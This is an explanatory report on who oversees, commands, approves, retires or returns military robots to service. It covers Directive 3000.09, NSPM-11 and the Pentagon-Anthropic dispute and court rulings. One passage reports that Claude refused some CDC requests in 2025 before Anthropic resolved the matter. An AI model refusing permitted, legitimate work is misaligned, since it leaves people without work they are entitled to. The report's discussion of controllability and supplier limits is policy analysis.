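# Who answers for a military robot: oversight, command, and the decision to retire it or return it to service

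## What is a military robot, and who stands over it?

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that armed forces use in the air, on land, on water or underwater, with or without weapons. A person may steer it remotely for a whole mission, or it may do some or all of the work on its own. The war in Ukraine has made such machines common. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, while other robots haul supplies, clear mines and evacuate the wounded.

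Sometimes a military robot does something unacceptable, such as hitting the wrong vehicle, drifting off course into a village, or continuing after its operator has told it to stop. Somebody then has to decide whether to switch it off, investigate, repair it, return it to service or scrap it, and somebody may have to answer for the damage. The same person seldom does all of this. The officer who ordered the mission can usually stop using the machine the same day, but usually cannot redesign it or withdraw every other machine of the same model. Officials who buy and certify equipment, often on another continent, make those decisions.

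### What the machine does and what the operator does

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that states have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Public debate often uses the American terms, which come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. (Since September 2025 the department has also been called the Department of War, and recent documents use either name.) The categories differ mainly in the operator's part in choosing targets, so a crude machine can fall into a higher category than a sophisticated one.

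In remote operation, a person who is not on board actively controls the machine. Examples include the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American aircraft whose crew sits at a ground station, and most of the small first-person-view drones in Ukraine, which a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. The word "uncrewed" can mislead here, because CSIS counts three to six people involved in hitting one target with one first-person-view drone, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

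A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An example is AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle over an area before diving into its target). A person flew earlier versions nearly the whole way and gave up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If the radio link failed, the onboard guidance could still chase the target that the operator had picked.

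The boundary of this category is unclear because the operator may select a group of targets. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them one at a time. If the swarm does, software has to match each tank to the original group, and it is unclear to what extent the operator still selected the targets.

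An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets on its own, but it is designed to let an operator step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Department of Defense treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as operator-supervised, with an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. Just Security notes that crews reportedly use the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, although the drones can operate with more autonomy.

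A fully autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies because it finds and destroys enemy radar emitters without a person choosing the particular radar. Russia's V2U is a newer and more doubtful example. Ukrainian intelligence has described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly carry out every step from search to strike on its own. CSIS says that no one has yet fielded complete onboard autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper it says Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. The Harpy is the safer example because the claim about the V2U began with Ukraine's intelligence service, and Ukraine is under attack by Russia.

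Many writers say a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. American doctrine looks set to move from the first toward the second. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes targeting principles approved in April 2026 that envisage AI initiating actions while humans monitor. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the principles concern future operations and the official was describing current practice.

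The Altius shows that a robot's category depends on how a force chooses to operate it at the time, so nobody can identify the category from the hardware. A 2021 UN report raised the same difficulty with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces used against retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked on its own, which its manufacturer disputes. Wreckage alone could hardly settle the question, because the same drone might have been operated either way.

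CSIS would widen the definition to include software as well as machines. It argues that the American test concerns a function, selecting and engaging targets, and that software can perform this function by assigning targets to hundreds of drones. The reasoning is sound, if limited, and it matters in practice because an officer can ground one faulty aircraft, but a fault in the software that directs a whole force may reach every machine connected to it.

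### Two chains of authority

A military robot in the United States is under two lines of authority. One, the operational chain, governs its use. By law, unless the President directs otherwise, this chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, who direct the units in the field. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a particular task, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

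The acquisition chain governs the robot as equipment. It runs through the military services down to programme managers, who each handle the purchase, upkeep and modification of particular types. For armed robots, the Department of Defense likewise separates responsibility for the equipment from responsibility for its use. The military departments design and test the weapons, train the operators and arrange the legal reviews. The combatant commanders use the weapons in keeping with their design, testing and certification, and must first get senior approval for any new use or modification that requires it.

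A field commander therefore has more power to limit a robot's use than to expand it. A commander who distrusts a robot can choose not to use it, unless ordered to by a superior. The commander needs others' consent to make it do more than they have cleared it to do, and usually also to change the type or get rid of it.

In the summer of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put most of the Pentagon's drone programmes under one official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, who answers to the Deputy Secretary. According to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026), the office decides whether a weapon advances through development and can stop any system from reaching the field. The office covers ground robots, most uncrewed boats and smaller drones. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee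 Military Drone Programs* reports that it also covers autonomy and swarming software, so the Pentagon already manages the purchase of software and machines together.

The services keep the largest programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray and medium uncrewed warship. Two robots in the same operation, under the same combatant commander, may therefore have different officials responsible for any changes to them.

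Hegseth also wants to bring the two chains closer together. In September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a combatant command under a four-star officer that would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and personnel that the services normally hold. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes him on moving "decisions and dollars closer to frontline units". The plan still has to go through Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on an internal memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop obtained. It sets the end of 2026 for talks with Congress on the command's acquisition powers and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. If legislation does not come, the memo's two signatories wrote, the Secretary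 "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

There is a good case for this, because a unit that finds a dangerous fault could reach the people able to fix it without going through a separate bureaucracy. But that bureaucracy is also a check. An officer who needs a robot for tomorrow's fight has reasons to judge it ready, and under the present arrangement somebody without those reasons usually has a say in the decision.

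### Owner, overseer, commander

People and institutions can own, command or oversee a military robot. The owner, usually a state but sometimes a contractor, holds title to the machine or its software. The commander orders its use. An overseer is anyone whose job includes checking the machine or what people do with it, including the operator at the screen, a safety authority and a legislature.

One office can combine these roles. US Special Operations Command is a combatant command, so its commander directs operations. The Department of Defense also lists that commander among the officials who develop and test armed robots and who must provide for monitoring them, in case a change in the design or the surroundings calls for new tests. The command also buys equipment and manages it on behalf of the United States, which holds the title. If a drone that the command developed struck the wrong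 house during one of the command's own missions, the same commander would have to answer for both the mission and the drone, though whether each was at fault would be a separate question. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could combine the same roles on a much larger scale.

### Leaving service and coming back

Retirement is permanent removal from service. A unit may retire a single robot because a crash has bent its frame, while the rest of the fleet stays in use. An armed service may also retire a whole model, in which case every unit stops using it and the programme office disposes of the remaining robots. The difference matters most when the fault is in the design or the software, because scrapping the one robot that malfunctioned leaves the same fault in all the others of that model.

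Militaries rarely need to decide whether to retire a single cheap drone or return it to service. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, and a drone that explodes on its target leaves nothing to retire. The important decision is whether to keep using that model or that version of its software.

Instead of retiring a robot, an authority can suspend its use by ordering that the machine or its whole fleet not operate until further notice. For aircraft, this is called grounding. A suspended robot may later be retired or returned to service.

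For the purposes of accountability, redeployment is the return of a withdrawn robot to operational use. It too can apply to one repaired machine or an entire type. The word can be misread in American records, because the US military also uses it for moving forces and equipment out of a theatre, to their home station or to another commander. A unit that ships a broken ground robot back to its base in Texas has redeployed it in this military sense, even if the robot is never used again. The term "return to service" avoids the confusion.

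Directive 3000.09 is much more exact about how an autonomous weapon enters service than about how it leaves. Its glossary defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use or putting it into use, but has no entry for retiring a weapon or returning one to service.

### A robot is equipment

In law a military robot is equipment, like a truck or a rifle, even if people in the defence industry call AI agents "teammates". It has no rank or duties, and no court can try it, however much of a mission it carries out alone. The Department of Defense therefore places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. Command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, likewise concerns human subordinates.

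*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is the most recent presidential statement on the subject and takes the same view. It defines "chain of command" as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective. A robot is not an individual, so it cannot be part of that chain, and an officer who gives it a task has not delegated the task to anyone.

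The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to observe how a system runs and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". An engineer who can read a drone's logs but cannot stop it has only part of this ability, as does an operator who has an abort button but cannot tell what the drone is doing. The definition does not specify who must have the ability or how quickly they must be able to use it.

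The memorandum's sentence making commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command" refers to obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention mistaken strikes. If a robot strikes the wrong house, the commander's duties come from the law of war and from Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the Secretary to update within 90 days in the same memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as vesting accountability for AI use in the military chain of command rather than in an outside regulator. That is a fair account of its general direction, but some readers have taken the memorandum to settle more than it does.

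## Who owns the machine, and what control does its maker keep?

The United States government owns most of the robots its forces use, and the Army keeps track of them much as it does trucks and radios. A property book officer keeps the formal record of what a unit has. The company commander usually signs for the company's share, then has a platoon leader sign for part of it, and so on down to the soldier who carries the drone. Soldiers call the signed form a hand receipt. Signing one makes a person responsible for looking after the drone and producing it for inventory, but does not make them its owner.

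If a drone goes missing or comes back broken, the Army can open a financial liability investigation. The investigating officer asks whether a person was responsible for the drone, whether that person was negligent or deliberately did wrong, and whether this caused the loss. If all three are true, the Army can make the person pay, usually no more than one month's basic pay. A sergeant who leaves a ground robot in an unlocked shed may have to pay if it is stolen, but nobody has to pay if enemy jamming brings down a drone whose crew followed the procedures.

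The investigation concerns only the government's loss. If a drone hits the wrong house and lands undamaged, the property officer has nothing to investigate, although the hand receipts can still help other investigators find out who had the drone that day.

These records will probably become less detailed for small drones. In July 2025 Hegseth told the services to account for such drones as consumables, like ammunition, instead of as durable property. That makes sense for machines that units expect to lose by the hundred, but a particular drone becomes harder to connect with a particular soldier.

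### When the contractor owns the drone

The military sometimes buys flying hours instead of aircraft, an arrangement known as contractor-owned, contractor-operated. From 2018, for example, the Marine Corps paid General Atomics, the maker of the MQ-9 Reaper, to fly surveillance missions over Afghanistan with company-owned Reapers and company crews.

In such an arrangement, the commander decides what the aircraft looks at, while the company employs the crew and maintains the aircraft. The contract determines who pays if the aircraft crashes. The commander has to go through a contracting officer to change what the company has agreed to do.

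### Owning the hardware and controlling the software

Even when the government owns a robot, it often has only a licence for the software. The licence sets who may use, copy or change the code. Under American defence procurement rules, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it generally gets unlimited rights and can give the code to anyone. If the costs were shared, it can usually let another company use the code for government work, but not for commercial sales. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower. Ordinary commercial software usually comes with the seller's standard licence.

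If a ground robot's braking software is faulty, an Army laboratory or a rival company could fix it with the source code and the right to change it. Otherwise the Army has to go back to the original maker, which may be slow, expensive or out of business. Legal rights are not enough if the government never ordered delivery of the code or the technical drawings. In April 2025 Hegseth told the Army to seek right-to-repair terms in its contracts, which would solve part of this problem.

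A maker may also be able to change a robot after selling it. A remote update could correct or introduce a targeting fault across a whole fleet overnight, or switch off a function. If the robot depends on a service that the supplier runs, the supplier can limit what the robot does by restricting that service, even though the customer owns it. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling its own drones through Starlink, the company's satellite service.

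But a supplier may have no such power if it hands over a finished copy of its software to run on the government's own computers. This difference mattered in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic makes the language model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that the Department of Defense was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, in an autonomous weapon. The dispute was about how the department might use Claude later, and whether Anthropic could rule out those uses.

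According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for defence work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

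On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, continued to exchange draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

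The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all business. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

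Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once a model was running on the department's systems, the company could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. To change Claude's behaviour there, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and cloud providers would test before anyone used it in operations. The two prohibitions were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

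Anthropic kept control over how it trained each model before delivery, and a maker can train a model to refuse certain tasks. Such restrictions can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one adapted for national security agencies. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

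### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth and Trump argued that decisions about how the military fights belong to the elected commander-in-chief and the officials he appoints. Company executives do not answer to voters. The law already forbids some uses, so a supplier that prohibits others that are lawful puts its own judgement in place of the government's.

Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policies. Still, requiring a call for an exception is a poor arrangement for a war, because a commander with a few minutes to decide could hardly wait for it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*,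 made a broader version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the military uncertain about what it can do.

Amodei did not claim a right to run operations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake, and that Anthropic knew this from training and testing it. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough from surveillance, because AI makes possible things the law was not written to address. He offered several times to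 help the department move to another supplier.

A supplier can defend limits based on reliability more easily than limits based on concerns about surveillance. The maker knows a good deal about how its product fails, and the department can check its claims about reliability by running its own tests. These limits should also end once the model becomes good enough. The argument about surveillance is largely about what the law should be, which is a question for Congress, although a company need not sell its product for a use it objects to while Congress decides.

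The government's case is strongest where the military cannot easily change suppliers. If Claude is built into another contractor's product, the department may discover a restriction only when it needs the prohibited function. But the department had already bought Claude with both prohibitions in place, and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### Two courts and two statutes

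Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March the California court granted it a preliminary injunction. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against court supervision of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The two orders concerned different statutes, although the Congressional Research Service described the refusal as undoing the California injunction.

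On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that this meant covert acts, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

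The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude manipulated its design and operation, and that Anthropic's motives did not matter. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract terms, not for its public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked.

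The appeals court's reasoning applies even if Anthropic cannot shut Claude down remotely. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude so that it would not perform certain national security functions. A company can design its next model that way even if it cannot change the one it has already delivered.

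The ruling may affect other suppliers too. According to the National Law Review article, a company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or push out software updates, could now count as a supply-chain risk. This is a commentator's reading, and no court has yet applied the ruling that way. If it is right, the makers of many drones could qualify, since they ordinarily send updates as part of product support.

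The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but does not ban Anthropic from the whole federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

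### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while both cases were under way. Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

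Section 2(c) of the memorandum instructs agencies to prohibit supplier interference in their contracts or to arrange the technology so that the supplier cannot interfere. Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) likewise expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. News reports tended to put this more simply. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, for example, describes the memorandum itself as barring companies from disabling AI systems without prior approval.

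Section 2(c) is about what a supplier is able to do, so a maker with a remote off switch could violate it even without using the switch. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after the words about modifying a system, and may not apply to disabling one. If it doesn't, agencies could not let a supplier keep an off switch even if the supplier promised to ask for approval before using it.

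Based on the evidence in the California case, the copies of Claude already on government systems would pass the technical part of this test. It is less clear whether a contractual ban on certain uses gives the company a "capability to prevent use", because the department would still be physically able to break the ban.

Section 3(b) penalizes companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. As far as the law permits, agency heads must direct the termination of contracts with these companies, including when the company is only a subcontractor. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They can also grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each one in writing to two of the President's assistants within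 30 days.

The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a requirement to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. Breaking Defense reads it as aimed at Anthropic, but notes that the National Security Agency was using the company's newer model, Claude Mythos, and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it. Both readings are plausible given the timing, but the text covers more than limits on government use. Section 2 also calls for reliable systems and forbids unlawful surveillance, so a maker that repeatedly delivered unreliable software could lose its contracts too. A single refusal would hardly count as a pattern.

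### What the military gains and what it gives up

Section 2(c) has a good military reason behind it. Suppose an engineer unit is using a robot to clear a path through a minefield, and the supplier switches off the navigation software because of an unpaid bill or a disagreement about the war. The soldiers behind the robot would be stuck. If the supplier can switch off the software over a network, a hacker might be able to do the same.

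But the supplier may be the first to find a dangerous fault. Suppose a drone maker learns from accidents in another country that its latest update causes drones to misidentify ambulances as military trucks. If it could withdraw the update everywhere, it could do so the same day. Under section 2(c), it would instead have to warn the government and wait. Officials who need those drones the next morning may put off a decision. The supplier could refuse to provide the next version, but it might lose its contracts under section 3(b) if it kept refusing.

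A supplier's off switch was never a very dependable safeguard. The company cannot see the battlefield, and shutting down a drone at the wrong moment could get people killed. It also has commercial reasons to keep a faulty product in use, though the prospect of lawsuits is a reason to shut it down. The rule changes little for software that already runs on closed government networks, such as Claude, because the maker had no switch to begin with. It changes more for drones whose makers still host or update the software.

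The government could keep the sole power to shut the robot down and still use what the maker knows. A contract could require the maker to report dangerous faults at once, and require a named official outside the unit using the robot to decide within a day or two whether to suspend the robot's use. Section 2(c) allows such a clause but does not require one, and it sets no deadline for answering a supplier's warning.

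## Who must approve a robot before it is used in war?

In the United States, a weapon that selects its own targets generally needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before full development begins, and again before troops use it. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which also exempts many weapons from this senior review.

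Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It excludes unarmed machines, however autonomous, as well as cyber weapons, mines and unguided munitions. A driverless supply truck therefore needs no approval under the directive, and if one runs over a villager, investigators will find no such approval.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it falls under an exemption, and most of the exemptions concern defence. A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is exempt if a sailor supervises it and can stop it. Nobody could approve each shot in a mass attack. The same exemption covers supervised weapons that protect a base with people on it. Weapons under this exemption may target only materiel (equipment such as missiles, drones and vehicles), not people.

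Supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels are exempt too, again only against materiel. This exemption is looser because it is not limited to defending against sudden or massed attacks. The directive also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as by jamming a drone's radio.

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review unless they have a mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. The drone swarm that Just Security describes is semi-autonomous and exempt if it is still attacking a group of tanks that an operator selected, but senior officials should have reviewed it if it is now choosing the tanks itself. A drone like the Altius, which can do more on its own than its crews reportedly let it do, is also hard to classify, because the exemption depends on how the department intends the weapon to function.

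Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment. The department's purchasing guidance is supposed to require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before use. But the service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether it needs senior review. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice, though the directive does not require it to.

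### Who signs, and what they check

Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

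Formal development begins fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. A laboratory can therefore build and try out an early version without the senior officials' approval. Fielding includes prototypes, so an experimental autonomous drone needs approval before a unit takes it into combat, just as a mass-produced drone would. A unit can use the experimental one in an exercise without approval.

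At the development stage, officials mostly check the weapon's design and the plans for it. They must verify that the weapon is designed to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and to break off or ask the operator for more input if it cannot. They must also verify that the design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. There must be plans for realistic tests, including tests of how the weapon performs when an enemy interferes with it, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

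Before fielding the weapon, the officials need evidence that tests have assessed how it performs in realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and that lawyers have completed a full review. Someone must also be monitoring for changes that could cause the weapon to fail, whether in its surroundings, the data or the way troops use it.

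The officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. This speed matters after an accident, when the military might repair a drone that engineers can correct in a week but retire one that needs a new sensor and a year of work.

These requirements allow for some mistakes. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the officials who approve the weapon must decide how much risk to civilians and friendly troops the mission justifies.

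In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in these senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. Other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and examined by lawyers, but after a waiver the senior officials no longer have to verify that this was done. The Pentagon's new drone office reports to the Deputy Secretary, who can waive the senior review for that office's weapons.

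### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define this phrase, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has lacked a clear definition.

The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand or approving every shot. Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend one hour destroying radars in a particular valley. She chooses the place, the time and the kind of target, but the drone selects the individual radars. Whether her judgment was adequate depends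 on what she knew about the valley, including whether a civilian airport had a radar there.

A flexible standard is reasonable, since a ship could not defend itself against twenty missiles if a person had to approve every shot. But after something goes wrong, it is much harder to establish that a commander exercised less than an "appropriate" level of judgment, when nobody had specified that level beforehand, than that an operator skipped a required check. The directive's narrower requirements, such as limits on time and area and an interface that shows the operator what the system is doing, are easier for investigators to check.

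### When the weapon changes

Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. A modified version needs a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if it differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The relevant differences are in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use. For example, if officials approved a drone for attacking tanks in open desert, using it against trucks in a town could require a new review even if its code has not changed.

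Combatant commanders must get approval for new uses of weapons, including exempt ones. For example, a commander needs approval before taking a supervised gun that defends a base against drones and setting it to pick out people beyond the fence.

Smaller changes do not need the senior officials' approval, but they still need testing. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can also require tests of any new "operating state". A drone might have separate states for searching, tracking and attacking. An update that lets it go straight from searching to attacking may require new operational tests of the whole system.

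The directive does not define "substantially", and the service that changed the weapon, and has promised it to its units, usually has to decide first whether to ask for another review. A robot that returns from a suspension with the same software, for the same missions, appears to need no new senior review, even if its original tests missed the fault. Other officials then decide separately whether to accept the remaining risk.

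Newer Pentagon guidance covers part of this problem by requiring a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams remain fully accountable for the code and must record the AI models and significant datasets they used to produce or test it. These records could help an investigator trace a bad update. However, a competent programmer may still approve a change without recognising how it will affect a drone's choice of targets.

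### Legal review and changing software

Most states also have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. That state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify who should carry out the review, and states do not have to publish the results.

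The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires one when the department intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. The legal review must address all applicable domestic and international law.

A weapons review covers the weapon and its expected uses, but it cannot establish in advance that every strike will be lawful. Lawyers might conclude that a drone can distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles well enough for use in open country, but the commander must still decide whether it is lawful to send the drone down a crowded road.

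A software update can invalidate even the general conclusion, because the lawyers rely on tests of one version of a program. Suppose engineers retrain the drone's image recognition to find tanks better in snow, and the new version also begins to mistake tractors for tanks. The airframe, warhead and official purpose are the same, so the engineers may regard the update as routine maintenance. If nobody tells the lawyers, their approval will still be on file for a weapon that now behaves differently.

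Article 36 does not mention software updates or specify how large a change makes a weapon new. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends including existing weapons that a state has modified in a way that alters their function. The American rule is clearer because it expressly covers modifications, but somebody still has to recognise a modification and report it. A sensible remedy would be for the lawyers to approve a weapon only within stated limits, such as a maximum rate of false identifications in a given kind of terrain. Engineers would then test each update against those limits and return the weapon to the lawyers if it exceeded them.

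### Britain and Australia

Britain is a party to the protocol, and military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out its Article 36 reviews. Since November 2024 the Ministry of Defence has also had a policy, JSP 936, that covers all of its AI. The policy can therefore apply to an unarmed robot that would fall outside Directive 3000.09.

Under JSP 936, each of the main organisations within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is responsible for ensuring that the organisation develops and uses AI in line with the ministry's ethical principles. Riskier projects need approval from further up the ministry. The American directive also assigns duties to specific offices, but its senior reviewers consider a weapon at two points and leave the monitoring to others. The British officer has a continuing responsibility, and if the Army neglected its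 duties under JSP 936, it would be fairly clear whom to ask.

Being clearly responsible for a policy is very different from being responsible for a strike. A senior officer who oversees hundreds of AI projects may know little about one drone's latest update, and JSP 936 does not make that officer criminally liable for how the drone's commander uses the drone.

Australia, another party to the protocol, has described its approach as a "system of control". In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed a sequence of checks that begins with the law and the weapon's design, continues through testing, legal review, training and the orders that govern an operation, and ends with an evaluation after use. This sequence reflects how a force controls a weapon more realistically than a single approval would. It also spreads responsibility over many people, and the paper offers limited help in deciding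 which of them should answer if every check seemed adequate and the weapon still hit the wrong target.

### The push for faster approval

Section 3(a) of NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and that period ended on 3 September. As of 2 December there was no public report of a new text, so the 2023 version remains the latest known. The department may have finished a revision without publishing it. It approved its revised targeting principles in April, and they became publicly known only when Bloomberg reported on them in June.

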